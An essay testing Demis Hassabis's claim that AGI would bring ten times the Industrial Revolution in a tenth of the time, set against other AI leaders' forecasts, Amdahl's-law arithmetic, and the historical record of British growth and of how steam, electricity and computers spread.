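# Could AI bring about ten times the Industrial Revolution in a tenth of the time? The claim tested on drug discovery and robotics

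## What is the claim, and who makes it?

The Industrial Revolution was the change from hand work and muscle power to machines, factories and coal. It began in Britain in the second half of the eighteenth century, took about a hundred years, and eventually led to a lasting rise in ordinary living standards, which had been almost unknown before. Demis Hassabis, the British scientist who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) to bring ten times as much change in a tenth of the time. He defines AGI as an AI system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. He does not think anyone has built one yet, but he expects one within a few years.

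The heads of two rival companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, make similar forecasts. In July 2026 a large group of economists signed a statement that sounds like them but commits the signers to much less. Most of these people give new medicines as their first example, and some give robots.

Hassabis has better scientific credentials than most people who make claims like this. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins. He also has a stake in the outcome. According to Nolan's *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026), he was chief executive of Google DeepMind until 5 August 2026. He now chairs the lab and is chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, according to Free Press Journal's *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul* (2026). He co-founded Isomorphic Labs, an Alphabet company that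 designs drugs with AI.

### How the wording grew

The tenfold figure is fairly new. In July 2024, Hassabis told Tony Blair at a conference in London that AGI would be "at least as big as the Industrial Revolution, possibly bigger". The Press and Journal reported that he likened it to electricity or even fire, but he gave no multiple or speed. A year later he gave both in an interview in The Guardian, quoted by Crouse (2025) in *AI Will Be '10 Times Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution'*: "10 times bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and maybe 10 times faster". The "maybe" applied only to the speed.

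Hassabis dropped the "maybe" on the 20VC podcast in April 2026, saying AGI would be "10 times the industrial revolution at 10 times the speed", over a decade instead of a century. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions* is the source for this wording. He repeated the claim at Stanford in May, in a conversation that McDowell (2026) published the next month. This time he multiplied the two tens to get "like a hundred X" of the Industrial Revolution, which he called "probably an underestimate".

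Hassabis then restored a hedge in his own essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, writing "perhaps 10x of the Industrial Revolution at 10x the speed". He published it on 14 July 2026, the date of an accompanying Axios interview, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Most of the essay is a plan for testing advanced models before release. He uses the tenfold claim to show why the plan matters and offers no calculation to support it.

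Hassabis speaks of tenfold "impact" but never names a unit. Output per person, length of life and the number of important inventions would all be reasonable measures, and they would give different answers. The hundredfold figure describes the change per year, not the total.

It is fair to ask whether the number is plausible, because he wants economists to act on it. At Stanford he complained that they are sceptical and want to know where AI shows up in GDP, the value of everything an economy produces. He answered that this is ten times the Industrial Revolution and asked them to please start planning for it. He may have meant the number only as a rough sense of scale, since he introduces it on the podcast with "I sometimes quantify", but economists would need an actual quantity to plan with.

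### What Hassabis makes it depend on

The claim holds only if AGI arrives, and the dates Hassabis gives for that have moved closer. In August 2025, PC Gamer reported that he expected it "maybe in the next five to 10 years". By April 2026 he saw a very good chance of it within five. In late May, Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) gave his prediction as four years or even sooner. Hassabis sees no change, and points to a forecast his co-founder Shane Legg made in 2010, which allowed twenty years. The year 2030 fits all of these statements, but the recent ones leave out the later half of the 2025 range.

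According to The Decoder's summary of the podcast, he said AI still needs continuous learning (the ability to go on learning after training ends), long-term planning, better memory and greater consistency. He described present systems as "jagged intelligences", which can answer a question very well when it is put one way but can fail at something elementary when the wording changes. He called AI "a bit overhyped" for that year and the next, but he thinks people underrate what it will do over ten years. AI's progress in 2027, whether disappointing or impressive, would therefore not settle whether he is right.

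The definition of AGI covers only cognition, so a system could meet it in full and be unable to lift a box. The Industrial Revolution was largely about spinning, smelting, pumping and hauling, so a comparison with it already assumes that a great deal of thinking will lead to a great deal of physical work.

Hassabis is more specific about medicine. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Google's Nobel-winning AI leader sees a 'renaissance' ahead*, reported Hassabis's belief that drug discovery could become "1,000 times more efficient" as it moves from the laboratory bench to computer simulation, with a golden era of discovery in ten to fifteen years. At Stanford he spoke of cutting the time discovery takes from years to months, and perhaps one day weeks, and its cost from billions of dollars to tens of millions or less. He hopes that at that price Isomorphic could find cures for neglected diseases without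 needing to earn anything from them.

Hassabis's model for this is AlphaFold. By his account, decades of laboratory work had produced about 150,000 protein structures before it, and a single one could take years. AlphaFold predicts a structure in seconds, and DeepMind put some 200 million of them online for free. That is more than a thousandfold gain, but only in one step of drug discovery. "Discovery" in these promises means finding and designing a molecule. Trials in patients come afterwards, and Hassabis allows a slower timetable for those. He also told the Stanford audience that there ought to be twenty AlphaFolds by now, and that his field should stop talking about curing cancer and do it.

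### A century of biology in a decade

The most carefully argued claim of this kind is two years older and comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic and a former biologist. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he predicted that AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years, a result he calls the "compressed 21st century".

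He counts the time from the arrival of what he calls "powerful AI", a term he prefers to AGI. It is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and works alone on tasks for days or weeks. It has no body, but it can direct laboratory equipment or people through a computer. Millions of copies run at once, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

Amodei argues that a very small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of all progress in biology. Most are tools for measuring living things or intervening in them, such as CRISPR gene editing, genome sequencing and the messenger-RNA technique behind the Covid vaccines. He thinks more talent could raise the rate of such discoveries tenfold or more, for three reasons. The same few researchers tend to make them repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck. Many could also have come sooner. Biologists had known of CRISPR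 in bacteria since the 1980s, but took about 25 years to turn it into a general editing tool. Finally, most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, so many teams, or many copies of an AI, could pursue them at the same time.

Unlike the tenfold slogan, this argument has premises one can dispute, but its evidence is thin. A scientist who has made one famous discovery gets more money, better students and more attention for the next, so repeated success is not evidence of skill alone. The CRISPR example also relies on hindsight. It is easy to see now which bacterial oddity was worth 25 years of attention, but much harder to say how many equally odd things would have led nowhere. Amodei calls the whole prediction a guess and expects many of the details to be wrong.

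He also lists what would limit the speedup, even for a very intelligent agent: the speed of the outside world (cells grow at their own pace), missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, laws and habits, and physics. He considers whether biology might go a hundred times faster and is very sceptical that a century of progress could fit into a single year. Hassabis's "hundred X" is thus a bolder figure than any in Amodei's main forecast, though their baselines differ, since Amodei starts from the present pace of one science, whereas Hassabis starts from the effect of the Industrial Revolution on everything.

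Forethought, a research institute, has extended the idea beyond biology. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to do the work of human researchers would bring "a century in a decade" of technological progress in general.

### Altman's case for more computing power

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, starts from compute, the computing power used to train AI models, run them or carry out experiments with them. Builders of data centres often measure it in gigawatts, by the electricity the chips draw. In *Abundant Intelligence*, Altman (2025) wrote that "maybe with 10 gigawatts of compute" AI could find a cure for cancer, or could instead give every student on earth a personal tutor. He argued for building more compute because nobody wants to choose between the two, and set out a vision of a factory producing a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week.

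The sentence about cancer begins with "maybe", so it is more a hope than a forecast. Altman posted the piece on 23 September 2025, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Sam Altman* (2025). The Decoder's *Sam Altman says scaling up compute is the "literal key* links the post to a planned $100 billion investment by the chipmaker Nvidia, and Altman calls more compute the literal key to more revenue. That doesn't make him wrong, but it does make the post partly a case for funding. The post also doesn't explain how the ten gigawatts would produce the cure.

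Altman gives some of his reasoning in two other posts from 2025. In *Three Observations* he writes that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Taken literally, this means that going from one gigawatt to ten gives the same gain in intelligence as going from ten to a hundred, so returns to compute fall steeply. He argues that ever larger investments still pay because the social and economic value of each equal step in intelligence rises faster than exponentially. This is the weakest of his observations because it concerns benefits that mostly have yet to appear, while the others concern test results and prices, which anyone can look up.

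The other post, *The Gentle Singularity*, deals with physical work. Altman suggests that if people build the first million humanoid robots in the ordinary way, those robots might then run the mines, lorries and factories that make more robots, as well as chip plants and data centres. Such growth would be self-reinforcing, but it depends on people building the first million robots and on the robots being able to do those jobs.

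### What the economists signed

The day before Hassabis published his essay, a group of economists released a four-sentence text called "We Must Act Now". Its organisers were Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, Ajay Agrawal of Toronto, Anton Korinek of Virginia and Tom Cunningham of the AI evaluation group METR. At its release it had more than 200 signatories, including sixteen Nobel laureates, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Two days later it had nearly 2,000.

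The text, which Axios (2026) printed in full, does not show that the economics profession is coming round to Hassabis's view. The signers write that AI "may" become radically more powerful over the next ten years, and that this "could" drive a transformation larger than the Industrial Revolution over a vastly shorter time. They give no multiple, no date for AGI and no growth forecast. They ask for more research and better institutions, so a person who gave the whole scenario a one-in-ten chance could sign in good conscience.

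The signatories include the economists Paul Krugman and Tyler Cowen, who agree on little else, and people from AI companies. The Standard's *Nobel laureates among more than 200 experts urging action* lists OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Korinek himself is on leave at Anthropic. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, signed even though he called the pursuit of AGI, in effect, an agenda for pushing people out of meaningful work. Axios attributed the broad agreement to the text being "tight and vague". The sharpest objection came from John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution, who was glad that no policymaker had tried to steer the steam engine and saw no reason to let them steer AI "before they have any idea what they're doing".

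The organisers would not dispute that economists don't know what to expect. Cunningham described the profession as driving in the fog, and Fortune (2026) summed up the statement as an admission that economists are flying blind. The statement is therefore decent evidence that serious people no longer find a change of this size absurd, but not that they expect one.

### From computing power to living standards

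Hassabis's claim depends on every link in a chain from computer chips to higher living standards. More compute has to produce more machine thinking, the thinking has to lead to discoveries, and the discoveries have to lead to physical products such as a pill, a robot or a power station. People then have to use the products widely, and that use has to raise their standard of living. Any of these links can fail while the others hold.

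Altman's logarithm already shows how the first might weaken, and Hassabis says bigger models still bring gains, though somewhat smaller ones than at the start. Discovery can stall for lack of facts. Amodei's example is particle physics, where very clever people have produced more theories than their accelerators can test, so a cleverer theorist would add more untested theories. Making the product is a separate problem, because a promising molecule on a screen still has to become a medicine, and a robot that works in a demonstration still has to be manufactured by the million.

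The next link is what economists call diffusion, the spread of a technology from first use to common and intensive use. It matters most for a general-purpose technology, one that many industries use and that prompts further inventions in each of them. Steam, electricity and computing are the standard examples, and Hassabis told his Stanford audience that AGI may be "the general purpose technology". If so, most of the benefit will come from what hospitals, builders and farmers do with it, and they will need time to learn how to use it. Amodei says nuclear power and supersonic flight worked but spread far less than they might have, and he blames regulation and misplaced fear. He thinks medicine is an exception because doctors generally use a good drug once they have it.

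Even wide use of a technology does not guarantee economic gains, which are usually measured by productivity, or output per hour worked. Economists also use total factor productivity, the output from each unit of labour and capital combined, to separate the effect of better methods from that of more machinery. A popular product may raise neither measure by much. Where productivity does rise, the gains may go to a few owners of the technology, as Agrawal worries in the announcement of the economists' statement.

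### The speed-up formula

A bottleneck is a step that nobody can speed up and that therefore limits the pace of the whole process. Amdahl's law, a simple formula from computer science, describes how much one bottleneck limits the overall speedup. It is named after Gene Amdahl, a computer designer who argued in 1967 that extra processors help a program only as far as they can share its work.

Suppose a project takes a time T, with its steps one after another. AI can accelerate steps that make up a fraction p of that time, and it makes them k times faster. The untouched steps still take (1 − p)T. The accelerated ones now take pT/k. Dividing the old time by the new one, T cancels out:

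speed-up = 1 / [(1 − p) + p/k]

As the AI becomes arbitrarily fast, k grows without limit, p/k approaches zero, and the overall speed-up approaches 1/(1 − p). For that limit to reach ten, 1 − p can be at most one tenth. A tenfold gain therefore requires that the steps AI can speed up account for at least 90 per cent of the elapsed time, and exactly 90 per cent is enough only if those steps take no time at all.

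If k is finite, p has to be higher. Setting the speed-up to ten and solving for p gives p = 0.9k/(k − 1). If AI makes its steps 100 times faster, those steps have to account for 90.9 per cent of the original time. At 20 times faster they have to account for 94.7 per cent, and at ten times faster for all of it, including the days spent waiting for cells to grow. Amodei's range for the working speed of powerful AI, 10 to 100 times human speed, covers all three cases.

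| Share of time that AI can speed up | Those steps 10 times faster | Those steps 100 times faster | Those steps instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

The figures in the table show how many times faster the whole project becomes. They help explain how AlphaFold can cut the time to find a protein's structure from years to seconds, a factor of many millions, and still leave the larger process much as it was. If finding the structure took up a tenth of some project, removing that step altogether would make the project only 1.11 times faster.

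People who cite the formula against AI tend to overlook that it covers only the time one project takes, not how many can run at once. Ten laboratories working at the old pace will produce ten times as many results a year as one, although the first result will come no sooner. In medicine, this means the number of new drugs per year can rise even if each drug takes as long as before. The distinction also clears up an odd passage in Amodei's essay, where he is open to a thousand years of progress in five to ten years but doubts that a hundred could happen in one, even though the first would require an average pace at least as high. The two views are consistent if the early results have to wait out a fixed delay and then arrive in great numbers.

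The value of p can also change. The formula assumes a fixed list of steps, but a good enough discovery can remove one. Amodei's example is an experiment on cells that teaches researchers what they could once learn only from live animals, which saves months of waiting. He expects the other factors to hold AI back heavily at first and less over time, though some, such as the laws of physics, will always limit it.

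## What would ten times the Industrial Revolution be in numbers?

Hassabis names no unit for "ten times", so this section starts with the measure economic historians use most, output per head, which is GDP corrected for price changes and divided by population. By that measure, the British Industrial Revolution was slow. Output per head grew 0.7 per cent a year between 1770 and 1870, roughly doubling over the century.

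### Checking the doubling

Nobody compiled national accounts in eighteenth-century Britain, so historians have had to reconstruct them. Broadberry and van Leeuwen (2010) made annual estimates in *British Economic Growth and the Business Cycle, 1700-1870*. For farming, they multiplied the acreage of each crop by its yield, which they took from farm accounts and inventories of dead farmers' goods. For industry, they used quantities such as bar iron output, and for printing they counted new book titles. Where they had nothing to count, they made assumptions, such as that domestic service grew at the same rate as the population. They then weighted each series by its share of the value of all output.

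By their figures, output per head grew by 0.19 per cent a year from 1760 to 1780, 0.56 per cent from 1780 to 1801, 0.25 per cent from 1801 to 1830, and 1.22 per cent from 1830 to 1870. At those rates, it almost exactly doubled between 1770 and 1870. Most of that growth came after 1830, when output per head was still only 23 per cent higher than in 1770.

*The Industrial Revolution and the Great Divergence*, a later survey (Broadberry, 2020), uses a revised series whose growth rates compound to a rise of about 84 per cent over the same hundred years, or 0.6 per cent a year. The Maddison Project Database, the usual source for long-run comparisons between countries, is not an independent check, because its British series rests on the same research. It also carries a warning, reproduced in Our World in Data's *GDP per capita*, that no official statistics fully cover the components of GDP before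 1900. A doubling is therefore a reasonable round figure, though slightly high.

The period was most unusual in that output per head rose while the population grew quickly. Britain's population tripled over the same hundred years, so total output rose about sixfold. English output per head had grown just as fast in the half century after the Black Death, at 0.76 per cent a year, but only because plague had killed so many people that the survivors had more land each. In the first half of the nineteenth century, output per head grew by 0.74 per cent a year while the population grew by 1.34 per cent. Broadberry concludes that the Industrial Revolution had less to do with faster growth than historians used to think, and more to do with the end of the long declines that followed earlier booms.

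### Why estimates of its start and speed differ

Older histories describe a much faster revolution. In 1962 Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated that output per worker grew 1.3 per cent a year between 1800 and 1830, fast enough to double in 54 years. Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley cut such estimates sharply in the 1980s, and later work has mostly supported their lower figures.

Walther Hoffmann's index of industrial production, which historians used for decades, overstated growth partly because of how it weighted industries. It had data for only 56 per cent of industry, and Hoffmann scaled everything up to reach 100 per cent. This in effect doubled the weight of cotton and iron, which were growing far faster than the rest. Crafts and Harley left those two at their true size and scaled up only the other industries. Cotton and iron were a small part of the economy for a long time, though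 most people picture cotton mills and ironworks when they think of the Industrial Revolution.

Historians know fairly well how rich Britain was in the middle of the nineteenth century. If it got there more slowly, it must have been richer in 1760, and some of the growth must have happened before then.

*When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) looks for that earlier growth in productivity, meaning total factor productivity, mainly using real wages and population. When land is fixed, each extra worker adds less to output, so wages should fall as the population grows. Between 1300 and 1450 plague halved the English population and wages rose. By 1630 both population and wages were back almost exactly where they had been in 1300, which suggests that productivity had not improved in more than three centuries. After that, wages were higher than the old pattern would predict.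 The paper dates the start of growth to about 1600, and estimates that productivity rose by 2 per cent a decade until 1800 and by 5 per cent a decade between 1810 and 1860.

The figure of 5 per cent a decade depends on what counts as productivity. A simpler version of their model gives 19 per cent a decade for the early nineteenth century, and a version that allows for growth in capital gives 16. Their preferred version, which gives 5, also allows for the declining importance of land. Before steam, most energy came from working animals, human muscle and firewood, all of which need land to grow food or trees. Coal removed that limit, and Bouscasse and colleagues count this as a change in the structure of the economy, separate from productivity. Productivity growth ten times as fast as it was then could therefore mean 5 per cent a year or 19, based on much the same historical record.

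### Engels' pause

Output per head is an average, and for decades most workers saw little of the increase. In a book published in 1845, Friedrich Engels described factory owners growing rich while their workers stayed poor, and Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, named the period after him. By Allen's figures, output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, but real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12 per cent. Over the next sixty years, real wages grew by 123 per cent and output per worker by 90 per cent, which narrowed the gap but did not close it.

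Allen thinks the new technology itself caused the delay. It raised the demand for capital, and the rate of profit roughly doubled, from near 10 per cent in the late eighteenth century to over 20 per cent in the middle of the nineteenth. Owners reinvested much of that profit. Once the country had built up as much capital as the technology required, wages began to rise in line with output.

Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, accepts that wages grew slowly but doubts that the rich took the difference. He corrects Allen's 46 per cent to 39. With newer data he finds that between 1770 and 1820 output per worker rose by 15.9 per cent and real earnings by 11.6 per cent, so there was little growth for anyone to take. He also points out that the cost of living is the wrong price index for measuring shares of national income. British workers made a great deal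 of cotton cloth for export, and its price was falling fast, so their wages rose more relative to the prices of what Britain produced than to the prices of what they bought. On that basis labour's share of national income hardly changed. Profits rose from 17 per cent of national income in 1770 to 31 per cent in 1860, but mainly at the expense of landlords.

Population growth is another likely cause of the slow rise in wages. Bouscasse and colleagues think it explains the pause, since more workers were competing for the same land. Crafts estimates that in earlier centuries a population boom of that size would have cut real wages by about a quarter, so even a small increase seems like an achievement.

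Crafts has the better data on output, but the wage figures are still disputed. Estimates of the rise in real earnings between 1780 and 1840 range from 12 to 46.5 per cent. Some economists cite the pause as a warning about AI, but Crafts says it is not an example of rapid labour-saving technology badly reducing labour's share. It is still a good warning about relying on averages, because on both Allen's and Crafts's figures a worker in 1820 lived only a little better than one in 1770. At ten times the speed, sixty lean years would become six, but only if the capital accumulation that Allen credits with ending the pause also went ten times faster.

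### Three readings of "ten times"

If output per head multiplies by M in ten years, its annual growth rate is the tenth root of M, minus one. "Ten times the Industrial Revolution" could mean at least three values of M, with very different outcomes.

| What happens in the decade | Output per head multiplies by | Growth per year | $50,000 a year becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One doubling, as in 1770–1870 | 2 | 7.2% | $100,000 |
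| Ten times the gain of 1770–1870 | 11 | 27% | $550,000 |
| Ten doublings in a row | 1,024 | 100% | $51 million |

A single doubling accounts for Hassabis's ten times the speed but not his ten times the impact. The most literal reading of what he said includes both by also multiplying the gain by ten. Doubling is a gain of 100 per cent, ten times that is 1,000 per cent, and adding it to the original output gives elevenfold. The ten doublings instead assume ten industrial revolutions in a row, each starting from the level at which the last one ended. This produces an economy almost a hundred times larger than the elevenfold one.

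If the "hundred X" that Hassabis mentioned at Stanford, and that some reports repeat, refers to compound growth, it fits only the ten doublings. Ten doublings in a decade is a hundred times as many per year as one in a century. Elevenfold growth is about three and a half doublings, so it is only about 35 times as fast as the original. It also comes to a hundred if the gain is spread evenly over the years, with output rising each year by 100 per cent of its starting level instead of 1 per cent, but economists don't normally measure growth that way.

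The historians' disagreements affect the results much less than the choice of reading does. If output per head rose by 84 per cent in the century instead of doubling, the three annual growth rates become 6.3, 25 and 84 per cent. Using total output instead of output per head makes a bigger difference, since repeating its sixfold rise in a decade would take growth of 20 per cent a year. But that rise includes a tripling of the population, which nobody expects by 2040.

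### The fastest growth on record

Output per head in rich countries now grows by roughly 1 to 2 per cent a year, and the United States has averaged a little under 2 per cent since the late nineteenth century. Even the mildest reading of the claim therefore requires growth about four times as fast as a rich country achieves in good times.

Some researchers use the comparison with the Industrial Revolution to mean far less. In *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, Ye, Tol and Wang (2026) model an upper-bound scenario in which AI's economic effect is comparable to an industrial revolution. Output per head in that scenario grows by 4.1 per cent a year in 2100, against 1.8 per cent without AI. Growth at that rate would make a huge difference over a lifetime, but it is well short of what is needed to double output per head in a decade.

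Growth of 7 per cent has precedents. South Korea's output per head grew at about that rate from the early 1960s to the mid-1990s. China's official figures show more than 8 per cent a year for three decades after 1978, although the economist Harry Wu's reconstruction, which Our World in Data describes, generally gives lower growth. Both countries thus went through something like a British Industrial Revolution about every ten years for three decades.

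Both were catching up, however, so they could use technology that already worked, whereas at the frontier someone has to discover it first. The steel mill, the container ship and the transistor had all been invented by 1962, and South Korean companies could buy or license the machines they needed and sell the products to richer countries. Capital was scarce, so each new factory added a lot, and millions of farm workers could move to jobs where they produced several times as much. Moving people off the land helped earlier latecomers too. Broadberry, in *British Economic Growth and Development*, gives it much of the credit for the United States and Germany overtaking Britain. A country can make that move only once, and South Korea's growth slowed as its income approached that of the leading countries.

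An optimist could argue that AI would give every country what South Korea had, a large stock of good designs ready to use. This is a reasonable argument for growth of 7 per cent a year but a poor one for 27 per cent, because South Korea and China took about a decade to double their output even with most of the inventing done in advance and very high rates of investment. They still had to build factories, train workers and lay roads. Faster growth than that would require machines to speed up the building as well as the inventing, as models of explosive growth assume.

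Very small economies have occasionally come close to 27 per cent. Equatorial Guinea did so for some years after foreign companies began pumping its offshore oil in the 1990s, though most of its people remained poor. No economy of any size has doubled its output per head every year for a decade.

### Is output the right measure?

Hassabis cites child mortality when he talks about what the Industrial Revolution did for people. In 1800 about a third of British children, and more than 40 per cent of children worldwide, died before the age of five. The figures are now about 0.4 per cent in Britain and under 4 per cent worldwide.

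Very little of that improvement came during the Industrial Revolution, at least for infants. From 1837, when official registration of deaths began in England and Wales, to the end of the century, about 150 of every 1,000 babies died before their first birthday. The rate was no better in 1900 than in the 1840s. Factory towns were especially deadly. In the 1840s life expectancy at birth was about 40 in England as a whole but below 30 in Manchester and Liverpool. Between 1900 and 1950 infant mortality fell by four fifths, to about 30 per 1,000, while output per head grew by only about half.

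Industry contributed to this later fall by providing the iron pipes, pumps and tax revenue that cities needed to bring in clean water and carry away sewage. But the fall also depended on the knowledge that germs cause disease and on governments' decisions to spend the money. If "impact" means children's lives saved, most of the British Industrial Revolution's impact took well over a century, and a tenfold speed-up should be calculated from that longer period.

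Child mortality also can't improve by ten times as much as it has since 1800. Saving every British child who now dies before the age of five would add about one eightieth to Britain's gain since then. Doing the same worldwide would add about a tenth to the global gain. That would be a great achievement, though much of it would come from getting existing vaccines, clean water and basic care to people who lack them.

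Output, by contrast, has no ceiling, but it leaves out some of the benefits that matter most. AlphaFold's free protein structures added almost nothing directly to GDP, and a cheap pill that replaced years of hospital treatment might even lower it. Hassabis could therefore be right about medicine even if the economists he wants to persuade saw little of the benefit in their figures.

Lifespan is a better test of Amodei's medical hopes because it still has room to grow. Life expectancy in England has risen by about 40 years since the 1840s. Amodei suggests that a compressed century of biology might double the human lifespan to about 150, a gain less than twice as large. A gain ten times as large would mean living to almost 500.

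## How long do new technologies take to spread?

Major technologies of the past took decades to come into heavy use. According to *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003), steam power made its largest contribution to British productivity from about 80 years after James Watt patented his engine, and electricity did the same for American industry about 40 years after the first power stations opened. If AI took as long as electricity, most of its effect would come after Hassabis's decade. But only some of the causes of those delays apply to AI, so the causes matter more than the length of the delays.

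### Steam

Thomas Newcomen's steam engines had pumped water out of mines since 1712. Watt's engine of 1769 needed less than half as much coal for the same work. But in 1800, Britain's steam engines supplied only about 35,000 horsepower, compared with 120,000 from water wheels. Steam supplied as much power as water in 1830, and nine tenths of the total by 1870.

To estimate what this did for productivity, Crafts adds two effects. The first is from giving each worker more steam power, weighted by the engines' share of national income. The second is from steam power getting cheaper. Between 1870 and 1910, for example, the yearly cost of one horsepower fell from £7.90 to £4.00 in constant prices. Multiplying that saving by the 9.66 million horsepower in use gives about £38 million, or 1.84 per cent of GDP. Spread over the forty years, that is roughly 0.05 per cent a year. He does similar sums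 for railways.

By this method, steam added 0.01 per cent a year to output per worker between 1760 and 1800, and 0.02 per cent a year between 1800 and 1830. That adds up to about 1 per cent over the seventy years. Steam's contribution peaked at 0.38 per cent a year between 1850 and 1870, and about two thirds of that came from railways.

Steam power spread slowly mainly because the early engines were expensive to run. They worked at low pressure. High-pressure engines used much less coal but needed much stronger boilers. Cornish tin mines adopted high pressure early in the nineteenth century because coal was so expensive there, but cotton mills had to wait until the 1840s for a better boiler. Steam power in a Lancashire mill cost about £20 per horsepower a year in both 1800 and 1830, so a mill owner with a good river had little reason to switch. By 1870 the cost had fallen to £8. Even then,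 mines and cotton mills used almost half of all steam power, and farms used hardly any.

Railways spread much faster. The first major line opened in 1830, and by 1855 the country's railway capital was worth 30 per cent of a year's GDP. This suggests that steam power spread slowly more because of the engine's limitations than because users were slow to adopt it.

Crafts's figures leave out indirect benefits, such as the cheaper foreign trade that steamships made possible. He thinks these were negligible before 1850, partly because inventors had designed the main textile machines for other sources of power. Counting them would therefore add to steam's contribution almost entirely after 1850.

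### Electricity

Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and a factory probably first used it to drive machinery the following year, according to Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983). In 1899 electric motors still made up less than 5 per cent of the capacity for driving machines in American factories. The share reached 25 per cent in 1909, just over half in 1919 and 78 per cent in 1929. Electricity was also slow to reach homes. Only 3 per cent had electric light at the turn of the century, according to a discussion of the economist Paul David's work in *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*.

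Early electric motors changed little inside the factory. In a steam-powered plant, one large engine turned a long iron shaft that hung from the ceiling, and leather belts ran from the shaft to every machine. The machines had to stand in rows beneath the shaft. It turned all day even when few machines were working, and if it broke, every machine in the room stopped. Most of the first owners to buy motors put one where the engine had been. In 1895, a single motor in the basement of a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts and belts.

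"Group drive" came next, with several motors each turning a short shaft for one set of machines. "Unit drive" then gave every machine its own motor and eliminated the shafts. Owners could now arrange machines in the order the work passed between them and run cranes overhead. They could also put up cheaper single-storey buildings, because the roof no longer had to carry tons of iron.

Most of the gain came from this rearrangement. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 per cent, but fuel was only 0.5 to 3 per cent of production costs, so the saving hardly mattered. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, an engineering professor, collected reports that often put the increase in output at 20 or 30 per cent, with the same floor space, machines and workers. The superintendent of a locomotive works said he would have installed motors even if they had needed several times as much power as the shafts.

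Engineers knew in 1901 what electricity could do, but the large gains in productivity came twenty years later. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, found that total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades, and then by more than 5 per cent a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, as one would expect if the increases had a common cause.

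Part of the delay was due to the price of electricity, which fell sharply only after about 1914, when large regional power stations took over from factories' own generators. But the main obstacle was that the old factories still worked. Scrapping a sound building to change its layout didn't pay, so most owners waited until they needed a new one. As late as 1962, a shoe factory in Maine was still turning its line shafts with electric motors.

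David and Wright attribute the growth in American manufacturing productivity in the 1920s only partly to electricity. War and then new laws had ended mass immigration from Europe, and industrial wages, relative to prices, were 50 to 70 per cent higher than a decade earlier, so employers had a strong reason to save labour. The new factories also suited workers who could keep learning new routines, and American high schools were producing many of them. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the 1930s its factories were about as electrified as American ones. But productivity in British manufacturing grew by only 1.9 per cent a year between 1924 and 1937, well below the American rate in the 1920s.

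### Computers

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that you could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Businesses had been buying computers since the 1950s, and IBM had launched its personal computer in 1981. Yet output per hour in American business had grown by only about 1.4 per cent a year since 1974.

It then sped up to 2.4 per cent a year between 1996 and 2001. Crafts uses estimates by Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, economists at the US Federal Reserve, to compare the contribution of computers, software and telecoms equipment with that of steam.

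| Technology | Period | Percentage points added to yearly productivity growth |
|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| | 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| | 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| | 1850–1870 | 0.38 |
| | 1870–1910 | 0.21 |
| Computers, software and telecoms, US | 1974–1990 | 0.68 |
| | 1991–1995 | 0.87 |
| | 1996–2001 | 1.79 |

Between the early and the late 1990s, computing's contribution to productivity growth rose by 0.92 percentage points and productivity growth itself by 0.89, so computing accounts for the whole acceleration. Even before 1990, when Solow couldn't see computers in the productivity statistics, they contributed more to growth than steam ever did. Part of that lead is statistical, because American statisticians count a more powerful computer as more capital and nobody can do quite the same for steam engines. Crafts estimates that this difference in measurement accounts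 for a little under 0.2 points a year, which still leaves computers ahead. He suggests that the real puzzle is why people expected so much from computers so soon.

They expected it partly because computers were easy to notice even when they still contributed little. According to figures that David and Wright quote, computers and similar office machines provided about 1.5 per cent of the services that American businesses got from their equipment in 1979, and over 18 per cent by 1992.

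The burst of growth lasted only about a decade and had faded by the mid-2000s. It came about 15 years after the IBM PC but 45 years after the first commercial computers, so the length of the delay depends on the starting point. The same problem affects AI, where the count could start with ChatGPT in 2022, with the neural networks of the early 2010s or, in Hassabis's view, with an AGI that doesn't exist yet.

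### Lags across many countries

Three famous cases could be unrepresentative. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010), the standard wider study, covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries, including some for transport, steelmaking, electricity and health care. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention.

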